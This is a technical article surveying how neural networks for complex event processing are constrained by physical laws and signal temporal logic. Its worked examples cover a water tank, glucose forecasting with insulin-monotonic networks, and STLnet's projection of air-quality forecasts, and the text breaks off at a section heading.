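# Physical laws and signal temporal logic constraints in neural networks for complex event processing

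## Complex events, physical laws and rules about time

Complex event processing (CEP) is the detection or forecasting of situations in a stream of data as the data arrive. A CEP system matches small events against a set of definitions and reports the larger events they form. *Processing Flows of Information* (Cugola and Margara) gives environmental monitoring as a typical use, in which an application must identify critical situations from raw sensor network readings. *Complex Event Recognition in the Big Data Era* (Giatrakos, Alevizos and colleagues) adds maritime surveillance and the detection of electronic fraud and cardiac arrhythmias. An ordinary database stores data first and answers queries later. *Neuro-Symbolic Complex Event Recognition* (Artikis) explains that a CEP system instead runs standing queries on data as they arrive, usually without storing the data and under strict limits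 on delay.

Many recent CEP systems use neural networks to interpret sensor data. The networks cope well with noise, but ordinary training does not ensure that their outputs obey conservation laws, capacity limits or timing rules. This is because training compares each predicted value with its target separately, as *STLnet* (Ma, Gao and colleagues) points out. A flood-forecasting network can therefore be accurate on most days and still predict water that has no source. Researchers have tried to prevent such errors by adding explicit rules to the network, its outputs or the surrounding system.

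### From sensor stream to complex event

An atomic event, which some papers call a simple or primitive event, is a short occurrence that a model can recognise directly from sensor data, such as a siren sounding or a person washing their hands. A complex event is a pattern of atomic events in time or space. *Scaling Online Complex Event Detection with Synthetic Supervision* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant employee who uses the restroom and later touches a kitchen surface without washing their hands in between. No single video frame or sound clip contains this violation, because it depends on the order of events and the absence of one of them. Any amount of walking or sitting may occur between the restroom visit and the touch.

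CEP has its own languages for such patterns. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion detection systems treat time, lists sequence, repetition, negation and time windows among their features. In *A Self-Adaptive Extensible CEP framework for the Cloud-Edge Continuum* (2026), the user sets up a detection job by specifying which event types belong together, how far apart in time they may be, and what complex event a match produces.

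*Toward Foundation Models for Online Complex Event Detection in CPS-IoT* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines ten test events for health monitoring. One occurs when a person uses the restroom and then starts typing without first washing their hands for 20 consecutive seconds. Another is three typing sessions within 60 seconds, and a third is brushing one's teeth for less than two minutes, with a pause of up to ten seconds allowed. All ten require only a limited memory of the past, so a finite-state machine can recognise each one. Such a machine is a small program that moves between a fixed set of states as events arrive. For the hand-washing rule, a flushing toilet moves the machine from "clean" to "unwashed", 20 seconds of washing moves it back, and typing in the "unwashed" state triggers the alert and resets the machine.

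The machine needs atomic events as input, but a sensor produces only raw readings. Eight hours of wrist movement at 100 readings per second come to 2.88 million data points. The standard pipeline therefore starts by cutting the stream into windows. In the health-monitoring study, each window is five seconds long, so five minutes of data make 60 windows. An encoder, a neural network trained beforehand on short clips, turns each window into a vector of numbers called an embedding. A detector then uses all the embeddings so far to label the current window. It should report a complex event only in the window where the pattern becomes complete, and label every earlier window "nothing detected", even if the event is already under way.

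A neural network can act as a classifier, a forecaster or a monitor in this chain. A classifier labels what is happening now. It can label atomic events and leave written rules to infer the complex event, or it can label the complex event itself. A forecaster predicts the next measurements from past ones. The rule then applies to a predicted trace (a trace is a finite sequence of measured or predicted values over time), so the alarm can come before the event. Artikis lists forecasting among the field's requirements because it lets people act in advance. A monitor runs beside another system, such as an insulin pump, and estimates from that system's signals whether a hazard is developing. A rule for a classifier constrains labels, while a rule for a forecaster constrains physical quantities that also have to agree with one another.

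### Signal temporal logic

Finite-state machines suit events that either happen or do not happen. Pressures, speeds and water levels call for a language with numbers in it. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced one in 2004, signal temporal logic (STL), so that a program could check automatically whether a continuous signal has a desired property. In a later overview, Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, work with a rule from circuit design. The size of a signal x must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger switches on, x must within 600 time units drop below 1 in size and then stay there for at least 300. In STL this becomes

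always ( |x| < 6 and ( trigger rises → eventually[0,600] always[0,300] |x| < 1 ) )

where the brackets after an operator give its time window, counted from the moment of evaluation. The trigger in this formula is a true-or-false signal, and an atomic event can enter a rule in the same way. "Do not start work for three minutes after a meal", another of the ten health-monitoring events, becomes "always (meal ends → always[0,180 s] not working)". Rules that count things, such as five mouse clicks after sitting down, fit a finite-state machine more comfortably.

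An STL formula can be evaluated as true or false, or as a number called the robustness. The robustness is positive if the trace obeys the rule and negative if the trace breaks it, and its size is the margin. The table follows the definitions for sampled traces in *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025). A and B stand for any formulas, f for any function of the measured values, and c for a constant.

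| Formula | True at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f > c | f exceeds c at t | f − c |
| not A | A is false at t | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | both are true at t | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | at least one is true at t | the larger of the two |
| always[a,b] A | A is true at every sample from t+a to t+b | the minimum over those samples |
| eventually[a,b] A | A is true at some sample from t+a to t+b | the maximum over those samples |
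| A until[a,b] B | B is true at some sample s from t+a to t+b, and A is true at every sample before that | for each s, the smallest of B's robustness at s and A's robustness up to s; then the maximum over all s |

The numerical column has the same structure as the logical one. "Always" is a long chain of "ands", so every condition must hold and the numerical version takes the minimum. The maximum is used for "eventually", a chain of "ors" in which one true condition is enough. Definitions of "until" vary in their details. Chevallier and colleagues require A to hold from the start of the window, t+a, while the usual definition requires it from t. The difference disappears when a is zero.

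The numerical reading came after the logic itself. Fainekos and Pappas developed it for a related language, metric temporal logic, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Donzé and Maler (2010) restated it for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* and added a measure for shifts in time. They objected that a yes-or-no answer is the same for a value barely over its limit and one far beyond it, although noise or a slightly wrong parameter could explain the small excess. The number is also useful for neural networks because training can aim to increase it, usually through a smooth approximation of the minimum and maximum.

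### A water tank

One example is a tank with vertical walls and a floor area of 10 square metres. A gauge reports the level once a minute, and two rules apply over four minutes: the level must always stay below 5 m, and it must eventually fall below 4 m.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (m) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 5 − level | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
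| 4 − level | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The robustness of "always below 5 m" is the minimum of the third row, 0.3, which depends only on the reading closest to the limit, at minute 2. The robustness of "eventually below 4 m" is the maximum of the last row, 0.1, which depends only on the final reading. The robustness of both rules together is the smaller of these values, 0.1.

Donzé and Maler restate a theorem of Fainekos and Pappas that if a trace has robustness r, every trace whose values stay within less than r of it gets the same verdict. The tank's trace has robustness 0.1, so a gauge error of at most 5 cm cannot change the verdict, but an error of 15 cm can, because the true level at the last reading of 3.9 m might then be 4.05 m.

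The theorem covers errors in height but not in time. If the same rise and fall had begun one minute later, the level at minute 4 would still be 4.3 m and the trace would break the second rule, but the score of 0.1 does not reflect this. A tank that had dropped to 3.9 m at minute 1 and stayed there would also score 0.1 on the second rule, with three minutes to spare. Donzé and Maler's separate measure covers shifts in time, though most work with neural networks uses only the margin in value.

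A sampled trace also leaves out whatever happened between the samples. Chevallier and colleagues warn that the same signal can make a rule true or false depending on when it is sampled. For example, the water could have risen above 5 m and come back down between minute 1 and minute 2 without affecting any of the five readings.

### What the mass balance adds

Both rules so far concern only the level. The tank also obeys a conservation law. Its floor area times the change in level equals the volume that flowed in minus the volume that flowed out. If flow meters record a net outflow of 4 cubic metres between minutes 3 and 4, and the floor area is 10 square metres, the level must fall by 0.4 m, from 4.3 m to 3.9 m.

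Suppose a neural network forecasts 3.5 m for minute 4 instead. The level still never reaches 5 m, with the same margin of 0.3, and it still falls below 4 m, now with a margin of 0.5. The forecast's robustness on the two rules together is 0.3, higher than the true trace's 0.1, even though the forecast implies that 8 cubic metres left the tank when only 4 did. Training a network only to raise its robustness on these two rules could therefore push it towards such forecasts.

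One could also write the mass balance in STL. Donzé and Maler note that the simple version of the language can relate values from different times only after turning them into true or false, but the balance needs two successive levels at once. The usual remedy is to compute a new signal first, as Ma and colleagues do for rules about the change in a quantity. For the tank, the new signal would be the imbalance, 10 × (new level − old level) + net outflow, which is 0 for the true trace and −4 for the forecast of 3.5 m. Requiring the imbalance to equal zero means requiring it to be at least zero and at most zero, and the smaller of those two margins is never positive. Even a perfect trace therefore gets a robustness of 0, which Chevallier and colleagues treat as undecided and Donzé and Maler count as satisfied. In practice, the engineer has to choose a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1 cubic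 metres, the true trace scores 0.1 and the forecast scores −3.9. These margins are in cubic metres while the earlier ones were in metres, so a minimum taken over all the rules depends on the choice of units unless someone rescales the margins first.

Notation is therefore not the main difference between an STL rule and a physical law, since STL is a language that can express a law, a safety requirement or a habit. Ma and colleagues' examples for cities include all three. Traffic on a road cannot exceed the road's capacity. Each day, one or more patrol cars should be near the school. A Friday concert brings at least 200 extra visitors into a neighbouring mall within two hours. The last two can be violated, and so can "always below 5 m", because real tanks do exceed their limits. A forecaster forced to obey that limit would be wrong on the day the tank exceeded it, when a correct forecast matters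 most. The mass balance equation holds even on that day, provided the walls are vertical and the meters cover every flow. If the tank leaks, the physical law still holds, but the equation in the computer is missing a term.

A physical law can also extend a timing rule to the moments between readings. Suppose the pipes cannot move more than 4 cubic metres a minute net, in or out. The level then changes by at most 0.4 m a minute, so it can have reached at most 4.85 m between the readings of 4.6 m and 4.7 m. In the other three minutes the level moved at its maximum rate throughout, so it could not have risen above the higher of the two readings on either side. The level therefore stayed below 5 m at every moment, which the five readings alone could not show.

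### Five places where a rule can enter

Whether the rule is a law or a requirement, the designer has to decide where to put it, and that choice affects whether the constraint can be soft or hard. A soft constraint is added to the training loss as a penalty, so the network may still break it. A hard constraint holds for every output because of how the output is computed. The tank example illustrates each option.

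- Training loss. The designer adds a penalty to the error that training minimises, for instance a multiple of the squared imbalance, which is 16 for the forecast of 3.5 m. Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, write the total as the task loss plus a weight times the sum of all violations. The result is a soft constraint: the network may trade a violation for accuracy elsewhere, and no penalty applies once training is over.
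- Correction of the output. After the network has produced a forecast, a separate step replaces a forecast that breaks the rule with the nearest one that obeys it, a step known as projection. Given the earlier level and the measured outflow, 3.5 m becomes 3.9 m. The constraint is hard as long as an obedient output exists and the procedure finds it.
- Network structure. The designer arranges the network so that the rule follows from its architecture. A network for the tank could predict only the flows, with a fixed final step that computes the level from them, and every forecast would balance. Other designs act on the internal representation, through a physics-aware embedding whose features or symmetries encode physical quantities or laws, and these do not always bind the final output.
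- A symbolic reasoner after the network. The network recognises atomic events, such as "inlet valve open" and "pump stopped", and a logic program draws the conclusion "overflow hazard". The program applies the rule exactly, but to whatever the network has recognised, right or wrong.
- A run-time monitor. A separate component checks signals or predictions against the rule while the system operates, and raises an alarm or hands over to a fallback. It changes neither the network nor, by itself, the forecast.

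The categories in the list are not cleanly separated. Logic in the network's structure can extend to single neurons. *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes logical neural networks, in which constraints on the weights make each neuron correspond to an "and", an "or" or an elementary statement. A system can also use the same rule in two places. Ma and colleagues correct the network's forecasts during training and let the network learn from the corrected versions. Afterwards the user can run the trained network alone, which is faster but doesn't guarantee that its forecasts follow the rule, or keep the correction step, which does.

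*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) gives a small example of reasoning under uncertainty. One network estimates the probability of a burglary from video, another estimates the probability of an earthquake from a seismic sensor, and the alarm formula is "burglary or earthquake". If the estimates are 0.1 and 0.2 and the two events are independent, the probability of an alarm is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. This calculation is correct given the estimates, but the logic cannot detect errors in them, such as when the video network misses a burglar in the dark.

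Monitors are also limited by time, because they may have to wait for more readings before reaching a verdict. At minute 2, a monitor for the tank can immediately report that the level has passed 5 m, but it cannot yet confirm "always below 5 m" because two readings are still to come. For "eventually below 4 m", it may be able to confirm success early, but it can confirm failure only when the window closes. A forecaster can fill in the missing readings, but the verdict then depends on the forecast's accuracy. Maler and Ničković describe monitoring as an incomplete method even when the data are complete, because it catches faults in the behaviours it checks without guaranteeing that the system is correct.

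Hard constraints have drawbacks even where they are feasible. Oneto and colleagues observe that strict logic often conflicts with noisy data, and that many systems assume their constraints hold everywhere although real environments change. A penalty lets strong evidence override a doubtful rule, while a projection enforces the rule even when a broken flow meter has made it wrong. Guarantees can also limit the rules and tasks a method can handle. Chevallier and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Liu, Xiao and Belta that modifies a network's output to guarantee that it satisfies an STL rule, but only for rules without "until" and for tasks that involve reaching or avoiding circular regions. The case for a hard constraint is strong for a conservation law with reliable meters, but weak for a rule about the crowd after a Friday concert.

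### What "within bounds" can mean

Papers in this field often report that a network's outputs stay within bounds, and the phrase covers claims of very different strength.

The strongest claim is that every output obeys the rule. It requires an argument about how the system computes its outputs, which no number of successful tests can replace. A guarantee for each forecast does not automatically extend to a sequence of forecasts, because a rule about time applies to the whole trace. A main point of the survey *Temporal Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Vannieuwenhuyze, Mimouni and Du Mouza, 2026) is that a prediction can look plausible at its own moment but violate a condition that can only be checked over the complete trajectory. For example, 4.3 m is an acceptable forecast of a tank's level for any single minute, but five such forecasts in a row break the rule that the level must fall below 4 m.

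A weaker claim concerns the average across traces. It is usually reported as the satisfaction rate, the share of predicted traces that obey a given rule. A rate of 98% means that two traces in a hundred broke the rule, but it does not measure how badly they broke it or whether they did so during the same event. Some papers report the average robustness instead, or in addition, as Ma and colleagues do. This average can be positive even when some traces break the rule. For example, three traces with robustness 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1 have an average of 0.3, although the third is a violation.

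An intermediate claim is that outputs obey the rule with a stated probability, say at least 95%. Donzé and Maler note in a footnote that such a probability applies to a set of behaviours, while any single behaviour either satisfies the formula or does not. The figure therefore depends on which set the researchers meant. If they estimated it from data collected in a dry summer, it may not apply in a wet autumn, so readers need to know how similar the researchers assumed future data would be to past data.

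All these claims are about the network's outputs. A correction step that keeps every forecast below 5 m does not change the actual water level. If the inflow is too large, the tank will overflow even though the forecasts have a satisfaction rate of 100%.

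## Glucose forecasts that get the effect of insulin wrong

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lets cells absorb glucose from the blood, so they have to take it as a medicine. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages organs in the long term, while too much drives it low, which can cause coma or death. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing with a continuous glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that connects them. The sensor gives a reading every five minutes in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL.

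The algorithm needs a forecast because an insulin dose can take up to 90 minutes to start working and stays active for around seven hours. In model predictive control, a model forecasts glucose under candidate doses and the controller delivers the dose with the best forecast. *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* (Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan) describes such a controller, built around networks learned from patient data. The choice of dose depends on how the forecast changes with the dose, which an ordinary accuracy test does not measure.

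Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, checked whether neural networks follow the rule that, all else equal, more insulin must never raise predicted glucose. An STL formula is evaluated on one trace, but this rule compares the forecast for one dose with the forecast for a slightly larger one. A network can break the rule even when each forecast looks normal by itself.

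### Three networks of nearly equal accuracy

The data came from the observation period of a clinical trial, in which people aged 11 to 57 wore sensors and pumps for about 38 days on average. The paper gives the number of participants as 24 in one sentence and 29 in the next. The networks had no meal input, so Kushner and colleagues discarded sequences in which a meal fell between the last input and the time of the forecast. They trained on 80% of the remaining sequences and tested on the other 20%.

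Each network takes the past 30 minutes of glucose readings and insulin doses, seven of each, and forecasts glucose 60 minutes ahead. M1 is a plain network with two layers of eight neurons. M2 follows a design by Dutta and colleagues in which glucose and insulin enter separate groups of first-layer neurons. This separation imitates physiological models, which first combine recent doses into a total of active insulin. M3 has the same layout as M2 but restricts the signs of its weights.

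M3 enforces a hard constraint that more insulin cannot raise the glucose forecast. The constraint holds if the weights along every path from an insulin input to the output have a product of zero or less, and no neuron's output falls when its input rises. M3 meets this condition by keeping first-layer insulin weights at or below zero and all later weights at or above zero. During training, the program sets any of these weights to zero if it takes the wrong sign. Insulin has its own neurons, so the first-layer glucose weights can take either sign.

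| Model | Root-mean-square error (mg/dL) | Forecasts within 20% of the true value | Can more insulin raise the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, plain | 46 | 63% | yes |
| M2, split | 47 | 62% | yes |
| M3, split with sign limits | 46 | 61% | no |
| Baseline: glucose stays as it is | 56 | 58% | no |

M3 was therefore at most two percentage points worse on one measure and no worse than M1 on the other. Kushner and colleagues describe the networks' accuracy as high, although more than a third of the forecasts were off by over 20%.

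### Searching for the worst case

To check a network, they compared two identical copies of it. Both copies receive the same inputs, except that the second gets up to 0.1 units more insulin at one position. A solver looks for the inputs that make the second forecast exceed the first by as much as possible. Because the neurons are piecewise linear, this search can be written as a mixed-integer linear program. If the largest possible difference is zero or less, the rule holds for every input within the limits. The limits were glucose between 40 and 400 mg/dL, changes of at most 25 mg/dL between readings, and a dose of up to 5 units at the tested position.

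M3 passed, but in M1 and M2 an extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise the forecast by roughly 25 mg/dL. In M2, the increase was largest when the extra insulin was added to the dose given 15 minutes earlier. The first counterexample was unrealistic because glucose jumped up and down between readings, so Kushner and colleagues repeated the search with 10,800 glucose histories from the trial data, varying only the insulin. The largest increases were almost as big. In one case, glucose had fallen from 81 to 43 mg/dL over half an hour. M2's forecast for an hour later was 181 mg/dL when the dose 15 minutes earlier was 0.21 units, and 208 mg/dL when it was 0.31 units.

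These are worst cases, and the study does not report how often the networks failed. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, measured how often other networks failed after training on data from 25 people. They added a 2-unit correction dose when glucose was at 180 or more and checked whether the forecast fell or stayed level, as it should. An LSTM, a common recurrent network, typically passed this check in 1% of the test cases. A second recurrent design passed in 11% and a transformer in 41%.

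### How training produces the wrong sign

Meals are the most likely cause. People take a large dose of insulin, called a bolus, when they eat, and glucose then rises because of the food. Suppose each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL. A person takes one unit with a meal that raises glucose by 30, so the net change is −20 + 30 = +10. Later the same person takes three units with a meal that raises glucose by 120, so the net change is −60 + 120 = +60. If a model receives the doses but not the meals, a line fits these two points perfectly, but its slope is (60 − 10) / (3 − 1) = +25 mg/dL per unit, which has the opposite sign to the true effect of −20.

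This is confounding, because the meal influences both the dose and the outcome. Recording the meals does not help much if the dose always rises in step with the meal. A dose that breaks the pattern does help, such as two units without food, after which glucose falls by 40. With this example added, a fit on dose and meal together recovers exactly −20 per unit, while a fit on dose alone still gives +25. The 2020 study discarded sequences with a later meal, but this still leaves in sequences with a meal eaten shortly before the forecast, when glucose from that meal is still entering the blood.

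Automated pumps add further confounding because they deliver more insulin when glucose is already rising. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, measured this confounding in a simulator, where they could replay the same day with different insulin. In the ordinary simulated records, each extra unit of basal insulin, the background supply between boluses, was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher. When they changed the basal insulin themselves, each extra unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. Five deep networks and one linear model trained on the ordinary records predicted the correct direction of the glucose change for only 4.7% to 9.5% of the basal changes.

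The training loss does not discourage such a result. It measures the average distance between forecast and outcome, and in the worked example the wrong line has a loss of zero. In the 2020 data, 98% of the insulin values were basal doses below 0.1 units, so a network could do well on average even if it modeled the effect of a bolus poorly.

M1 and M2 broke the rule least severely when glucose was high and much more severely when it was normal or low, which is when an unnecessary dose of insulin does the most harm. Kushner and colleagues suggest two reasons for the better results in the high range. It had more data, with 48% of the glucose values in that study above 180 and only 6% below 70. It also included correction boluses, which people take without eating, so glucose visibly falls afterwards.

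Errors also grow over a long forecast, particularly when a model uses each prediction as input for the next. Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026), in *Interventional Flow Matching*, trained such a model with and without a loss term that scores the complete two-hour forecast. Leaving the term out raised the error from 9 to 12 mg/dL at 30 minutes and from 24 to 52 mg/dL at two hours. Unknown future meals and doses add uncertainty, and a network trained to minimize average error may predict a middle course between several possible futures.

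Finally, conditions change once the model is in use. A model with the slope of +25 forecasts well as long as the person eats in the usual proportion to every dose, but it fails the first time a controller gives insulin without a meal. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues describe this as a change of dosing policy. The training data reflect how people and pumps used to choose doses, and the controller chooses them differently. Test data collected under the old policy cannot reveal the problem.

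### Dosing from a wrong forecast

The full line in the example is change = 25 × dose − 15. Suppose glucose is at 70, no meal is coming, and the controller aims for 110. The line predicts that 2.2 units will produce the needed rise of 40. In reality, 2.2 units lowers glucose by 44, to 26 mg/dL. The pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered. Commercial systems at the time of the 2020 study also could not deliver glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose, so the person would have had to notice and drink something sugary. Sankaranarayanan, Heckman and colleagues, in *Learning and Verifying Conformant Data-Driven Models for Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the models they learned from clinical trials "dangerously flawed" and warn that using them in an artificial pancreas could be deadly. The 2020 study tested forecasters without a controller.

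The same line also causes the opposite mistake. At 250 mg/dL, a dose of zero gives the lowest forecast, so the controller withholds insulin that the person needs. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, found this behaviour in a simulation based on one patient's records. They trained two LSTMs, identical except that the second passed insulin and carbohydrates through fixed filters, which spread each dose or meal over the hours in which it acts. At 30 minutes, the plain network's error was 21.4 mg/dL and the filtered network's was 21.7, so choosing by accuracy would have favoured the plain network. However, an analysis of each input's contribution showed that insulin raised the plain network's forecasts.

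Prendin and colleagues then used each network to choose correction doses in five replayed periods after meals. The plain network recommended no insulin, and median time in the target range stayed at 60.9%. With the filtered network, it rose to 80.7%, with no time below 70. Two forecasters of equal accuracy can therefore give very different advice, though five periods from one patient selected for careful record-keeping cannot show how common the problem is. A monitor trained with STL safety rules might still catch some dangerous doses.

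### What a monotonic network guarantees

A network like M3 is monotonic in insulin, meaning that raising any insulin input lowers the forecast or leaves it the same, whatever the glucose history. This follows from the weights, so it holds even for inputs far from the training data. It rules out the first mistake above, because the forecasts would never lead a controller to add insulin in order to raise glucose.

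The guarantee does not cover the size of insulin's effect, which may be zero. The baseline in the table satisfies the rule because its forecasts don't depend on insulin. The constraint also does not remove the confounding. In the worked example, the best-fitting line that never rises is flat and gives a forecast of +35 for every dose. M3's measured response to insulin was smaller than that of M1 and M2. Too weak a response is also dangerous. If a model predicts a fall of 5 mg/dL per unit when the true fall is 20, a controller set to lower glucose from 150 to 120 will give six units, and glucose will fall to 30.

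Namazi and Shakeri found a related problem in their linear model, which predicted the direction of a bolus's effect correctly in 85.7% of cases but picked the best of 14 bolus options in only 6.25% of episodes. The best trained forecaster picked the best option in 31.25% of episodes. Using the same option in every episode, chosen in hindsight, would have been correct in 47.5%.

Sign limits also restrict the shape of the response. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains that networks combining them with the usual activation functions can represent only convex curves. In M3, each further unit of insulin must therefore lower the forecast by no more than the previous unit did, even if the data follow a different pattern. Bounded activation functions are an older alternative, but *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) warns that poorly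 chosen starting weights can then stall training.

M3 forecasts one value, 60 minutes ahead, and the rule also does not determine when insulin starts to act or whether a recent dose should count for more than an older one. The guarantee covers only a single pass through the network. If someone fed M3's forecasts back in to look further ahead, extra insulin would lower the first forecast, but that lower value could raise the next one because the glucose weights are unconstrained.

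### Physiology as a penalty or as structure

Later models are designed to get more than the sign of insulin's effect right. Zhang and colleagues train a network alongside a small physiological equation with four personal parameters and penalise disagreement between the two forecasts. This soft constraint raised the network's share of correct responses to a correction dose from 71% to 85%. The physiological equation alone reached 100%, but its forecasts were less accurate. The two parts of the loss pulled the network's weights in nearly opposite directions throughout training, so one had to be traded off against the other. The 85% includes forecasts that did not change at all, and the typical forecast fell by only 3.9 mg/dL an hour after a dose of two units.

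Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues constrain the size of the insulin effect directly. Their penalty applies whenever the model's local response to insulin leaves a range that excludes zero, so a model is also penalized for ignoring insulin, though less than for reversing its effect. On simulated patients, the score for correct direction rose from 0.48 to 0.94, but the two-hour error rose from 18.3 to 24.9 mg/dL, a much larger increase than M3's. They state that the penalty does not guarantee the behaviour of a complete forecast.

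A model that builds in only the timing of insulin's effect on glucose can still get the direction of that effect wrong. *SSMCGM-Stream* (Isaac and Patel, 2026) gives its forecaster learned curves for how insulin and food act over time. The forecaster's three-hour error was 27.05 mg/dL, close to the best competing model's 26.90. But its predicted glucose rose at first in response to insulin, before the expected fall at higher doses. Isaac and Patel warn against interpreting this response as causal, because only about a third of the correction boluses in their data occurred in isolation.

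Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*, build more of the physiology into the network's structure. They replace each equation of a physiological model with a small network that receives only the quantities in that equation, and they formally verify that each network behaves as its equation requires. The simulated data cover 323,400 days, 60% of them used for training, and include doses that are deliberately too large, too small or late. These doses weaken the link between meals and insulin that misled the earlier networks. A second network adapts the model to each person. Across 394 of these digital twins, simulated glucose was in the target range 75.1% of the time, against 74.4% in the real records. That comparison uses the doses people took, so it does not test the twins'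 forecasts for any other dose.

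## Air quality forecasts corrected to obey temporal rules

The sign limits in the glucose networks worked because the rule concerned the direction of one input's effect. A rule with a time window, such as "pollution must fall below the limit at some point tonight", is harder to express as limits on single weights. In 2020 Ma and colleagues published STLnet, which leaves the network's design alone and corrects its forecasts. The networks they tested are now old and the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but the correction step is still a clear example of projection onto an STL rule.

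### Six kinds of rule

Ma and colleagues sorted the rules that matter for cities and similar systems into six kinds and wrote one synthetic test for each. The numbers follow the order of the tests.

| Kind of rule | Example for a city | Rule in the synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Resource constraint | The energy sent to all buildings together stays below a limit | Two values stay at or below 1 in steps 0–8 and above 1 in steps 14–19 |
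| 2. Consecutive changes | In a mall with fewer than five exits, the number of people changes by at most 1,000 in ten minutes | Two values change by at most 100 per step |
| 3. Correlation over time | If ten cars pass one junction, at least ten pass the next within five minutes | Every five successive steps contain at least one 1 and one 0 |
| 4. Reasonable range | Traffic stays within the road's capacity | Two waves stay between −1 and 1 |
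| 5. Existence | A patrol car is near the school at some time each day | Each of two values rises above 0.99 at some step |
| 6. Unusual cases | A Friday concert fills the mall next door | After a spike in one value, another stays above 9 for nine steps |

Users can write down limits they already know or extract rules from past data. Extracted rules need more care because the method assumes the true values obey them, and a maximum derived from a mild year may not hold in a smoggy one.

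### From a formula to a list of ranges

Before training, a program rewrites the STL formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives. Each alternative gives permitted ranges for some of the values at some of the times, and a trace obeys the rule if it stays within all the ranges of at least one alternative.

To turn a rule into a list of alternatives, the program first moves every "not" inward until it applies to a single comparison, so that "not always below 5" becomes "at some time at least 5". It writes out each "always" as a chain of "ands" and each "eventually" as a chain of "ors", then multiplies out the brackets as in school algebra. For example, "(A or B) and (C or D)" gives four alternatives: "A and C", "A and D", "B and C", and "B and D".

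Ma and colleagues give an example with one quantity, x, at times 0 to 3. The rule is that x must always be at least 1, and must be at most 5 at some time from 1 to 3. The second condition can be met at time 1, 2 or 3, so the list has three alternatives. Suppose the network forecasts (0, 6.1, 7.2, 0.5).

| Where x is at most 5 | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
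| at time 1 | at least 1 | 1 to 5 | at least 1 | at least 1 | 1 + 1.1 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.6 |
| at time 2 | at least 1 | at least 1 | 1 to 5 | at least 1 | 1 + 0 + 2.2 + 0.5 = 3.7 |
| at time 3 | at least 1 | at least 1 | at least 1 | 1 to 5 | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

The change is the sum of the absolute differences (the L1 distance). Within each alternative, moving each out-of-range value to the closer end of its range and leaving the others unchanged gives the nearest trace. The last alternative requires the smallest change, 1.5, so the corrected forecast is (1, 6.1, 7.2, 1).

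This forecast is exactly at the limit of 1 at two times, so its robustness is 0 and even a tiny error could make it violate the rule. The paper's definitions are inconsistent about this case. In the main text, a value equal to the limit satisfies a comparison, but the evaluation counts a robustness of 0 as a violation. A stricter rule, such as "at least 1.1", would provide a margin.

Adjusting values one by one works only if each condition concerns a single value at a single time. A limit on changes links neighbouring values. For example, the readings 100, 350 and 300 break a rule that no rise may exceed 100. A program that cuts the first rise to 100 and keeps the later fall of 50 produces 100, 200 and 150, a total change of 300 from the original readings. Lowering only the middle reading to 200 also obeys the rule, with a total change of 150. Conditions on sums over several places cause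 the same difficulty, as do conservation laws, which need a projection that treats all the values together.

Before training, the program also shortens the list of alternatives by comparing them in pairs. If every trace that fits A also fits B, it deletes A. This is safe because B is always at least as close to the forecast as A. For example, if A allows values from 1 to 3 and B allows 1 to 5, a forecast of 7 has to move by 4 to fit A but only 2 to fit B.

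Proposition 4.2, the paper's justification for this step, has the inequality backwards, placing A at most as far away as B. The proof in the *Supplementary Materials* relies on the nearest trace in the larger set also being in the smaller one, which need not be true. If the printed inequality were right, the program would be deleting the nearer alternative. The deletion rule is correct, so the mistake does not affect the guarantee.

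### Student and teacher

The student is an ordinary forecasting network that predicts the next steps from past measurements. The teacher is the same network followed by the correction step, and it has no weights of its own. For each training example, the student makes a forecast and the teacher checks it against the rule. If the forecast obeys the rule, the teacher returns it unchanged, and otherwise it returns the nearest trace that does. Training then reduces the loss

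β × distance(forecast, measured values) + (1 − β) × distance(forecast, teacher's version)

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The distances in the loss are Euclidean, although the search for the nearest trace uses the L1 distance.

For the forecast (0, 6.1, 7.2, 0.5), the distance to the teacher's version is √(1² + 0.5²), about 1.12. Reducing this distance raises the first and last values without changing the middle two. A loss based on robustness, such as the one Chevallier and colleagues propose, would act mainly on the first value, where the violation is largest. Training on the measured values also moves the student towards forecasts that obey the rule, but it penalizes all errors in the same way, while the distance to the teacher's version measures only the part of the error that breaks the rule.

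After training, the student alone is faster, but only the teacher's output is guaranteed to obey the rule. The guarantee requires that some trace obeys the rule and that the formula means what its author intended. Ma and colleagues point out that it holds even when the forecasts are inaccurate.

### The synthetic tests

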